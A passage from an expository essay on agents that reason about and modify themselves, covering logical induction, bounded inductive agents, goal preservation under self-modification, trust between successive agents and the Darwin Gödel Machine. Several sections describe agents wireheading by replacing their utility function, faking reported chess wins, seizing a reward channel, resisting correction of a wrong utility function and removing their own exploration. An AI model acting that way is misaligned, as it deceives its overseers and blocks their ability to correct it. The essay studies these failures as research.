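| 1 | $0.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | $0.64 | $1.12 | $0.88 | 0.30 |
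| 3 | $0.67 | $1.23 | $0.77 | 0.28 |
| 4 | $0.70 | $1.32 | $0.68 | 0.27 |
| 5 | $0.72 | $1.40 | $0.60 | 0.25 |

With only these traders, the price would approach 90 cents but never pass it. The full algorithm eventually includes traders who buy at any price below a dollar, and they push it towards a dollar.

### How slowly it runs

An ordinary program can calculate each day's prices in finite time, without an oracle. However, the obvious method is to try every combination of prices on finer and finer scales, and ten sentences priced in whole cents already have about 10^20 combinations.

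A cleverer search can't make a logical inductor run as fast as the traders it has to resist. If a trader could calculate each day's prices in polynomial time, it could trade in the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", buying if it is and selling if it isn't. Continuity wouldn't prevent this, because the trader could work out the price in advance and place a fixed order. It would gain at least 50 cents on every trade, so the market wouldn't be a logical inductor.

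Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs isn't very transparent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation the reasoner needs for a given task.

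### Recognising patterns before the proofs arrive

Logical induction's main advantage is that its prices can be right long before a proof appears. If a polynomial-time program writes out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

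If the price stayed below 99 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least a cent and repeat. This proves that the price must eventually rise, but gives little indication of when. Suppose the proof of the nth sentence arrives on day 2^n. This trader makes its first five purchases on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and its sixth on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. Cleverer traders would correct the price sooner, but the theorem gives no bound on how long the correction takes.

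Three of the theorems concern halting. Each applies to a sequence of programs that a polynomial-time procedure can write out, although the programs themselves may run for much longer:

- If every program in the sequence halts, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" approaches 1.
- If every program in the sequence provably never halts, this price approaches 0.
- If none of the programs halts, whether or not there is a proof, the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for every computable function f.

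For example, let every program in the sequence be G, which searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the probability assigned on day n to G halting within 10^n steps approaches 0, even if Peano arithmetic can't prove the conjecture. An agent that only needs G to keep running until some deadline can therefore end up with the right belief without an oracle.

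But the agent can't generally check that these theorems apply to the programs it faces, because even if the first trillion programs in a sequence halt, the next one might not. Accurate beliefs about each deadline also don't make the agent certain about all of them. If G never halts but Peano arithmetic can't prove this, the price of "G halts" settles strictly between 0 and 1. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" also settles strictly between 0 and 1, even though the price of "no proof of up to f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction" approaches 1.

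The final prices nevertheless determine the answer to every halting question. If a program e halts, there is a proof that it does, so the final price of "e halts" is exactly 1. If e doesn't halt, a theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues implies that the final price is at least C × 2^−k below 1, where C is a positive constant and k is roughly the length in bits of the sentence's shortest description. Anyone who could read the final prices to enough decimal places could therefore solve the halting problem. Conversely, a program with a halting oracle can calculate the final prices to any precision, because they are limit-computable.

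The market only approaches these prices, though. As with other limit-computable answers, no computable rule can always determine when a price is close to its final value.

### Beliefs about its own prices

A logical inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, whereas a halting oracle can't answer every question about programs that call it. Take a sequence of sentences, one for each day, and consider the statement "the inductor gives today's sentence a probability between 0.6 and 0.7". On days when that probability is inside the range and not too close to either end, the inductor's probability for the statement approaches 1 over time. On days when it is clearly outside the range, the statement's probability approaches 0. The margin that counts as "too close" shrinks over time, but the theorem guarantees nothing within it.

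Sentences that contradict their own price fall within this margin. Suppose a gate accepts a candidate on day n if the market prices "the candidate will output 1" at 95 cents or more, which represents a probability of at least 95%. The candidate q_n calculates its own price, then outputs 1 if the price is below 95 cents and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of "q_n outputs 1" approaches 95 cents and stays so close that no polynomial-time trader can profit by guessing whether it will be above or below 95 cents.

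The proportion of these candidates that output 1 keeps returning to about 95%, so the probability is a reasonable summary of the series. But the gate is wrong about every candidate, because each one outputs 1 exactly when the gate rejects it. With a reflective oracle, the corresponding gate was wrong half the time because its answers were random. Here the price is an exact number that can be calculated with enough work, but the fast traders can't calculate it in time.

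### Trust in its later beliefs

An agent that relies on proofs runs into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to trust the conclusions of a successor with the same axioms. A logical inductor can trust its own later probabilities in a weaker sense. Roughly, on the assumption that it will give a sentence S a probability above 95% in a thousand days, it gives S a probability of at least about 95% today. Its current probabilities also come to match the values it expects them to have later, so it doesn't keep predicting that it will raise a probability without raising it now.

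This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the market gives high probabilities to statements about its later beliefs without proving that those beliefs are true. The threshold for trusting a later price also can't be perfectly sharp. Let S be "the price of this sentence in a thousand days will be below 50 cents". If we assume that the later price will be 50 cents or more, then S is false, so today's conditional probability should be close to 0, not above 50% as trust would require. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a condition that takes effect gradually as the later price rises past the threshold.

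The theorem applies to later prices in the same market, and only approximately on any given day. It doesn't cover a successor that forms its beliefs by another method. The theorem is also about what a successor will believe, whereas an agent deciding whether to build a successor needs to know what the successor will do.

### The value of actions not taken

An obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to calculate the expected reward of each action, assuming the agent takes it, and choose the action with the highest. This requires the probability of each reward given each action, which is the inductor's probability for "the agent takes this action and gets this reward" divided by its probability for "the agent takes this action".

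Suppose the agent can take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar note every day, and starts out believing that it would get nothing if it reached for the 10. It therefore takes the 5. Traders who know better might buy shares in "the agent takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars", but they can't make money by correcting the mistake, because the agent never takes the 10 and the shares are worthless every day.

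The theorems about prices don't help, because they limit the error in each price but not in the ratio between two prices. If "the agent takes the 10" costs a millionth of a dollar, "the agent takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars" should cost the same. An error of a millionth of a dollar in the second price is enough to make their ratio, the conditional probability, 0. This failure resembles the spurious proofs that the chicken rule was meant to block, but it can happen without any proof.

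Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit this objection to Scott Garrabrant. If the agent occasionally took every action at random, the bets would pay out and traders could correct the prices. But Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise. They note that an agent can earn less by minimising regret (the gap between the rewards it got and those it could have got from other choices), which is a common standard in learning theory.

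An agent also has to decide on a particular day, and the definition of a logical inductor doesn't restrict the prices on any single day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is changed to zero. Early prices can also be inconsistent with each other. A market might price "S and R" at 12 cents and R alone at 1 cent, which would make the probability of S given R 1,200% if the definition of conditional probability didn't cap it at 100%.

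The algorithm also doesn't focus its computation on the question the agent faces. An agent that must decide by Friday whether to launch a successor, for example, would want to spend that computation on sentences about the successor.

### Learning which promises to believe

Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent only on the rewards it receives, which avoids the problem of actions not taken. Their boundedly rational inductive agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

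The agent considers a list of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within a certain time limit. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to reject it. The agent must have followed its recommendations in some set of test rounds, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises in those rounds must grow without limit.

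One of their examples shows why a logically omniscient agent can't exist in every environment. Option a0 pays 1/2. Option a1 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a0 on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that picks the best option would know its own choice in advance. If that choice were a0, a1 would be worth 1, so the agent should take a1. If it were a1, a1 would be worth 0, so the agent should take a0.

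A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take a0 without ever needing to know what reward a1 would have given. The hypothesis "take a0, which gives a reward of 1/2" is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent therefore estimates its own reward to be at least 1/2. Since it can't overestimate in the long run, its average reward must reach 1/2 too, which is possible only if it takes a0 almost every time.

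The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor. Whenever the agent acts on the hypothesis that taking only box 2 pays a million, it receives the million, so it learns to take only box 2 without an oracle or a chicken rule. It also learns sensible values for calculations it can't finish. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.6 and the other gives a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. If nobody can predict such digits within the time available, the agent learns to take the 0.6, because the digits average 1/2.

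### An auction between hypotheses

An ordinary program can run such an agent as a series of auctions. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder receives the resulting reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for an option worth 0.4 loses 0.5 every time it wins with a bid of 0.9, so it soon runs out of money. One that promises 0.4 breaks even.

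Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that it can be tested again after an unlucky start. For example, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. Hypothesis 1 would then get about 14 over the first million rounds, enough for about 28 tests that each lose 0.5. The total allowance per round shrinks towards 0, and so does its effect on the agent's estimates.

The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, apart from some trivial cases, the agent can't run within the same time limit as its hypotheses. It therefore isn't one of the hypotheses it considers, unlike agents that share a reflective oracle. It doesn't need to be, because it judges hypotheses by their results, not by whether they describe the world correctly.

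Two agents of this kind can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. But the theorem permits almost any pattern of play in which both do better than they could guarantee for themselves, so it doesn't predict which pattern they will reach.

As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory of this kind could tell us in practice at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent also aims only at the reward for its present decision and ignores the effect on later decisions, a serious restriction for an agent that can rewrite itself. To test a hypothesis that recommends a new successor, the agent has to launch that successor. If the successor deletes the archive or removes the auction, the agent may have no later round in which to use what it has learned.

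## Do agents still keep their goals when their reasoning is limited?

An agent could predict the effects of each modification and reject any that would harm its goals, instead of launching a successor to test it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to do this, because it is more likely to achieve its goals if its later versions still pursue them.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of Omohundro's argument for an agent that always finds the best action. The proof fails for an agent that is only nearly optimal. In the worst case, its successors achieve no utility.

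### Actions that choose the next policy

At each step in this model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. In a variant, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, which is then the best one for that function. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the score at step t by γ^(t−1) and adds up the results. If γ is 0.9, the second step counts 0.9 times as much as the first and the third 0.81 times as much, and the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

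The agent can switch to any policy that has a name, and it knows what the switch will do. Some policies have no name, because a policy's actions include naming other policies, which means there are always more policies than names. A guarantee for this agent should also cover real agents, because they would have fewer ways to modify themselves.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the environment responds only to the agent's actions in the world, and that the utility function neither rewards nor punishes modifications. They want to show that a designer doesn't need a rule against self-modification. Such a rule might also prevent useful changes, like switching to faster code.

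### Three ways of valuing the future

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for wins. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it enters the command depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
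- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

Suppose normal play has an expected value of 6. After the command, the agent would play carelessly and score only 1 by its original utility function.

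| Agent | Value of normal play | Value of the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Enters the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps playing |

The hedonistic agent always gives the command the highest possible value, however well it plays chess. Everitt and colleagues worry that it might afterwards care only about surviving, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent doesn't seek out the command but has no reason to avoid it, so it might wreck itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its utility function alone. The Gödel machine is realistic in this sense because its target theorem accounts for whatever the new code will do.

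A realistic agent may still cheat by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened, because its utility function here is the reward that the interface reports. The result about self-modification doesn't cover this kind of cheating.

### Why a realistic agent keeps its goals

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to also acts optimally, by the original utility function. The argument goes one step at a time:

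1. Suppose the agent's current policy acts optimally, and the agent considers switching to a policy R that would act badly after some percept e.
2. The agent could instead use a policy that acts optimally after every percept. R does no better than this policy after any percept, and it does worse after e.
3. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so the expected value of R is strictly lower.
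4. An agent that takes the exact best action never chooses an option with a strictly lower value. It therefore doesn't switch to R, and the same argument applies at the next step.

The agent may still rewrite itself, but only in ways that are no worse by its original standard. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This left open whether the agent might pick a different policy that looked equally good, and the newer proof covers those policies too. But it applies only to situations that the agent's own actions can lead to, so a successor may have terrible responses to situations it will never reach.

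Designers may not want an agent to preserve its goals so firmly. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on the agent optimising perfectly. Suppose the expected value of R is 0.005 below the best. An exact optimiser rejects R, but an agent that accepts any option within 0.01 of the best may switch to it.

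### Small errors that grow

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) calculate how much a self-modifying agent with limited reasoning can lose. An ε-optimiser is an agent whose choice has an expected value within ε of the best available.

Discounting gives later losses less weight. If the agent's future from step t onwards is worth δ less than it could be, that loss counts as only δ × γ^(t−1) at step 1. An agent that stays within ε of the best at step 1 can therefore lose up to ε/γ^(t−1) from step t onwards, or 1/(1 − γ) if that is smaller.

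Tětek and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that earns 1 per step and one that earns nothing. Let ε be 0.01 and the discount factor γ be 0.9, which makes the best possible future worth 10 from any step. The agent uses a new policy at each step, and each policy names the next one. The first 66 policies take the useful action, and all later ones take the useless action.

| Step | Loss from this step onwards | Upper bound |
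|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0096 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.097 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

At step 1 the agent is an ε-optimiser, because the collapse is still 66 steps away. The loss then grows about tenfold every 22 steps until the agent earns nothing. Reducing ε to 0.001 would delay the collapse by only about 22 steps. Heavier discounting brings the collapse closer. With ε at 0.01, the agent acts usefully for 917 steps if γ is 0.99, but for only 8 if γ is 0.5.

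An ε-optimiser that can't modify itself doesn't decline like this, because its one policy has to stay within ε of the best at every step. In the example, only the first policy meets that standard, and the policy at step 45 already falls short by almost 1. The loss would never exceed ε if every policy had to come within ε of the best from the step where it took over. But an agent that values everything from step 1 has little reason to require this.

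How much the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If γ expresses how much the designers care about later steps, they lose less than 0.01 by their own standard. But if they introduced γ only because planning far ahead is too hard, the agent can ruin a future that they value as much as the present. The gate with a fixed step limit had a similar problem, since it ignored slow successes altogether.

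The bound also holds only on average over what the agent might observe. Suppose one percept has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the agent switches to a policy that is optimal unless this percept comes next and useless if it does. Seen from step 1, the later steps together are worth at most 9, so switching lowers the expected value by at most 0.009. An agent with an ε of 0.01 may therefore switch, even though it will get no value afterwards if the percept occurs.

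These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every nearly optimal agent would do so badly. They leave open what happens if large errors are rare or if the agent knows how unreliable its own choices are.

### Errors that stay the same size

Other agents choose perfectly but have the wrong utility function, beliefs or discount factor. Tětek and colleagues give an upper bound on the loss from each kind of error. The examples below again use γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

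| What is wrong | Upper bound on the loss from step t onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices are up to ε below the best | ε/γ^(t−1), or 1/(1 − γ) if smaller | 0.01 at step 1, 10 at step 67 |
| Utility function is off by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Probabilities for the next percept are off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Discount factor is γ instead of a higher γ* | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂ γ | 8.5 out of 20, if γ* is 0.95 |

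Only the bound for imperfect choices depends on t. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still picks the best successor by that function, so the proof for realistic agents applies to it. Its successors inherit the mistake but don't add to it. The factor of 2 appears because an agent can overrate one plan and underrate another. If each of its estimates is off by at most 0.1, the plan it prefers may be up to 0.2 worse than the best one.

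Self-modification doesn't make these errors worse, but they can still do harm. If the agent's probabilities are off by up to 0.1 instead of 0.01, the bound rises to about 9.5 out of 10. A wrong discount factor can also lead the agent to choose a much worse plan. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. With a γ of 0.9, it values these plans at 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the early reward. With the correct factor of 0.95, the plans are worth 6.0 and 14.0.

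When an agent has several of these faults at once, the bounds add up. Only the part due to imperfect choices grows with time.

### Trust based on expected utility

The agents discussed so far can work out the value of every policy they might switch to. An agent that can't do this has to trust its successor's reasoning, and agents that rely on proofs then face the Löbian obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead study agents that maximise expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other, it doesn't prefer to do so.

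Under this definition, the agent only has to expect that leaving its successor alone will turn out at least as well as changing it, even if it believes the successor will sometimes be wrong. This avoids the step that Löb's theorem blocks, which is proving that the successor's conclusions are true.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't show that agents that reason probabilistically would trust their successors, so Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which they would.

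The agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), because other decision theories often give agents a reason to modify themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 45 dollars on average. Once an ordinary agent sees heads, it has nothing to gain from paying and refuses, so before the toss it would want to modify itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent pays without modifying itself, because it chooses the response that looked best before the toss.

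The version called UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in one calculation. Demski and colleagues show that it never strictly prefers to modify itself in a fair environment, where rewards depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and so earns the same reward. This proves little about whether agents can trust their later judgement, though, because an agent that has already fixed all its future actions doesn't need to.

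UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately, so it has to rely on choices it hasn't made yet and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first press before making the second. It gets 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 0.8 probability that its other press is red, pressing red has an expected payoff of 4 dollars and pressing green 2, so it presses red. It would do better to modify itself to always press green.

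Demski and colleagues first rule out such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when considered separately. Under this assumption, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself in a fair environment. They find this unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only by assuming, without justification, that its decisions are good.

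### The foresight assumption

Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion by having the agent reason about how it makes decisions. Suppose UDT 1.0 can fix today what it will do tomorrow. The proof compares this with leaving tomorrow's choice open:

1. Fixing tomorrow's action is worth the same as behaving in the same way today without the modification, and then taking that action tomorrow anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
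2. So fixing the action is worth at most as much as the best combination of an action today and an action tomorrow.
3. Suppose the agent knows only that tomorrow it will take the action that belongs to the best combination. It then expects at least as much as the best combination is worth. This is the foresight assumption.
4. The agent is certain that the action in the best combination will also look best on its own tomorrow. This rules out cases like the two buttons.
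5. The agent is certain that it will take whichever action looks best, because it knows its own decision procedure.

Leaving the choice open is therefore worth at least as much as fixing it. A further assumption is that each modification fixes only one later choice and can't trigger another modification.

Demski and colleagues call the foresight assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax", where argmax means the option with the highest value. The agent doesn't have to know which action it will take, but its estimate of that action's value must not be too low. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They acknowledge that the assumption almost defeats the purpose, which was to trust a successor without predicting its choices.

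Suppose an agent will choose among 1,000 plans tomorrow. It values plan 412 at 0.90, and no other plan is worth more. But it hasn't compared all the plans yet, and it expects only 0.85 from "whichever plan looks best tomorrow". It would therefore prefer to commit to plan 412 today. If its estimate of plan 412 is too high, it loses the chance to discover this by thinking longer.

### When foresight is only approximately right

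*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 note on a personal website, contains a proof that an error in the foresight assumption leads to an error no larger in the conclusion. The proof is correct for a single decision. Only step 3 uses foresight, and the other steps are exact. So if the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, no modification can look more than ε better than leaving the choice open. In the example with 1,000 plans, ε is 0.05. The result covers every modification only if the same ε applies to every later choice the agent could fix in advance.

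This doesn't limit the total loss over many decisions. A hundred decisions with an error of 0.01 each might add up to a loss of 1, and the proof doesn't exclude this. If the agent discounts the future, a much larger loss later can also count as an error of only 0.01 today, as in the example with 66 useful policies. The theorem excludes that example because it doesn't allow one modification to trigger another. But Demski and colleagues hope to weaken this restriction considerably, which might make the exponential loss possible again.

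*Tiling Without Omniscience* also argues that the average error shrinks to zero if the agent learns by the method of Oesterheld and colleagues, in which hypotheses promise rewards and lose influence when the rewards fall short. This part doesn't appear to be fully proved. The conclusion has to hold for modifications the agent never makes, and experience can't correct the agent's beliefs about those, just as it couldn't correct the beliefs of the agent that never took the 10-dollar note. A key lemma covers only conditions with positive probability, but the paper applies it to actions whose probability may be zero.

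A later theorem in the note requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often. This gives the agent evidence about what the combinations are worth. But it still has to believe that a modification it never makes would be worth the same as the matching combination. The agent might also remove the requirement to explore, which Everitt and colleagues warned realistic agents may do.

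Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as mathematical sketches, and think a realistic version needs a theory of agents that haven't finished thinking. They start from logical induction, which fits badly with updateless decision theory (UDT) because a UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

### The cost of accepting nearly optimal actions

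The proofs that realistic agents and UDT 1.0 preserve their goals exactly both depend on exact foresight. A realistic agent rejects a bad successor because it detects even the smallest shortfall. UDT 1.0 leaves its later choice open because it doesn't underestimate what that choice will be worth.

An ordinary program can't always detect such small differences. In Leike and Hutter's results, an agent that knows its environment doesn't need an oracle if it accepts any action within ε of the best. But choosing a slightly suboptimal action is the only error Tětek and colleagues study that self-modification can make worse. An agent that avoids the oracle this way therefore needs a further safeguard, such as a rule that holds every successor to the same ε from the moment it takes over.

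## Is it sound to begin with unlimited computation?

A result about an idealised agent may or may not hold for an agent with realistic limits. Two FairBots still cooperate when their proofs must be short, but an agent that is only nearly optimal may stop preserving its goals. Researchers disagree about whether to study the unlimited agent first. Some, mostly at or near MIRI, defend a method they call unbounded analysis, in which they ask what a program would do on an impossibly large computer, or sometimes with an oracle. Critics think this method leaves out the hard part of the problem or focuses on the wrong kind of agent. We can compare these views with what happened to the Gödel machine, because researchers have since built several self-improving systems named after it.

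### The case for unbounded analysis

Supporters argue that if we can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we don't yet understand what solving it involves. Their main example is chess.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He thought gears could carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but could not choose a chess move because the position on the board doesn't determine it.

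Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess contains the idea that Poe lacked. Using only mechanical steps, like those of arithmetic, a machine can go through every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of the game. A game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the number of possible games is finite. The machine then labels each final position as a win, loss or draw and works backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.

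Shannon estimated that a fast machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move this way. He then described programs that look only a few moves ahead and judge the resulting positions by, for example, counting the pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, using further ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice. Supporters of unbounded analysis accept that an unbounded solution may come decades before a practical one. But they think Poe couldn't have begun to write a practical program, because he didn't know what it should calculate. They credit Turing and others with changing this by working out the theory of computation before general-purpose computers existed.

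A solution that assumes unlimited computation still has to be complete enough to write down as a program. Someone might define perfect chess as always making the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and write a paper of formulas about it. They would discover that the definition was incomplete when they tried to write the code that calculates goodness.

AIXI has a similar gap. Its definition is complete for an agent that is separate from its environment, but not for one that might damage its own hardware. We could add a term for the value of an action's effects on the agent itself, but nobody knows how to calculate that term, even with unlimited time. Supporters still count AIXI as progress because an exact definition lets critics show what the agent would do wrong, such as seizing control of its reward channel.

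### Answering a bad solution with a new requirement

A model that assumes unlimited computation can be complete and still be useless. For example, an agent could judge each possible successor by simulating it exactly. This is a valid solution if computation is unlimited, but it avoids the problem of how an agent can trust a successor it can't predict.

Supporters' rule for such cases is to state exactly what is wrong with the solution and require the next one to fix it. Here, the agent must be larger than any program it simulates, so each successor would have to be weaker than the last. The next solution must therefore let the agent approve a successor without knowing what it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried to meet this requirement with an agent that reasons about its successor's code, but it ran into the Löbian obstacle.

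Supporters see the obstacle as evidence that this model preserved a real difficulty, though they accept that the difficulty might come from the use of formal logic. They also limit the method to problems that people still find confusing. Working out how a hypercomputer could steer a car would be of little use, since ordinary computers can already do this.

### Oracles as shorthand for prediction

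Hypercomputers can also simplify a model. According to LessWrong, modellers sometimes give an agent an oracle just so that it can predict another agent, without claiming that this prediction requires impossible powers. For example, a program that may run for a billion steps can predict one that stops within a million steps by running it. Without an oracle, anyone proving a theorem about these two programs would have to keep track of both limits.

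This defence works if the result depends only on which agent can predict the other. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can work out what its predictor will do, the outcomes were the same whether the stronger party had a longer search or a stronger oracle. The defence fails for the chicken rule, because no ordinary program can follow that rule for proofs of every length. The surest way to check whether an oracle is only shorthand is to build a version without it.

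### When the limit is the problem

A solution that assumes unlimited computation may have no practical counterpart. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for a version of chess on an n-by-n board, the time needed to play perfectly grows exponentially with n. Chess programs succeed by giving up perfect play, and we can't determine from Shannon's exhaustive search which approximations will work.

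A theory that ignored computing time would also treat a learning problem that may be impossible in practice as an easy one. Suppose a learner sees random binary numbers with 1,000 digits, each with a yes or no answer. The true rule picks some of the digits and answers yes if an odd number of them are 1, but one answer in ten is wrong at random. A few thousand examples are enough to identify the rule, and a learner with unlimited computation can find it by testing all 2^1,000 possible rules. Nobody knows a practical way to find it, and some encryption schemes rely on there not being one.

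Some researchers build such limits into their models from the start. In her learning-theoretic agenda, first published in 2018, Vanessa Kosoy looks for agents that run in feasible time and have a provable bound on their regret. Oesterheld and colleagues also define their agents as having limited computing time. With this approach, the theorist has no idealised computing power to remove later. However, an efficient learner can't do well in every computable environment, so the theorist also has to find a set of environments large enough to be interesting but easy enough to learn.

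### Is an agent that relies on proofs the right model?

Other critics accept simplified models but doubt that real AI systems will resemble agents that rely on proofs. When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper appeared in 2013, one critic suggested that we could equally well model a self-improving AI as a national economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions. With so many possible models, any particular one seemed to this critic unlikely to be relevant.

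The critic compared AI to early bridge building. Engineers had trillions of possible designs, but a single test showing that a material was too weak ruled out every design that used it. The critic expected experiments to narrow down AI designs in the same way, and thought safety research would then become much easier.

Yudkowsky replied that a first model doesn't have to be the right one, because ideas carry over to other models and failures can be informative. For example, an agent that relies on proofs can let an untrusted program suggest actions while a trusted one checks the proofs. This works because learning more never invalidates a proof. But new evidence can lower a probability, so the arrangement doesn't carry over directly to an agent that maximises expected utility. He thought being able to state this difference was already progress.

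Another critic, a graduate student with experience of program verification, pointed out that an agent can choose successors that are easy to check. For example, the agent could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every group that might follow each one, including doubtful cases. If no path through the list reaches a bad group, the successor is safe, and an ordinary program can check this. The critic also noted that people predict each other fairly reliably without formal proofs.

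A defender of the work on tiling agents replied that human reasoning isn't reliable enough. If a system changes itself a billion times and each change has a one in a million chance of corrupting its goals, we should expect about a thousand corruptions. Program verification can be reliable enough, but it works through the details of a known program. The first system in a long series can't verify the millionth this way, because a much more capable system will design it. The first system needs a general argument that safe designers build safe successors, and for agents that rely on proofs, this leads back to Löb's theorem.

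I think the defender is right that being able to check simple successors doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. But the critics could still be right that real systems would improve themselves in some other way.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace proofs with tests. They think it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For instance, a tool for running tests might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how its language model was trained. A faster search for proofs wouldn't solve this, because nobody can write down axioms that describe the tasks the agent will face.

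The system begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that lets it edit files and run commands. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the code around it changes. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
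3. The resulting child attempts tasks from a coding benchmark.
4. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code.

A child agent doesn't have to be better than its parent. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them.

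Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse without the archive, and also when the original agent made all the changes.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that the SWE-bench result comes from a subset of the tasks, which the system used in stages to save money. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that gains over a whole run don't show whether a particular change fixes the failure that prompted it.

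Like Schmidhuber's design, the Darwin machine is a program that edits its own code, but it can change less of itself. It can't alter the archive, the way it picks parents or the language model. Lu's framework counts the language model and the benchmark results as outside resources, so the higher scores show that the agent has learned to use these resources better, not that it can decide questions it couldn't decide before.

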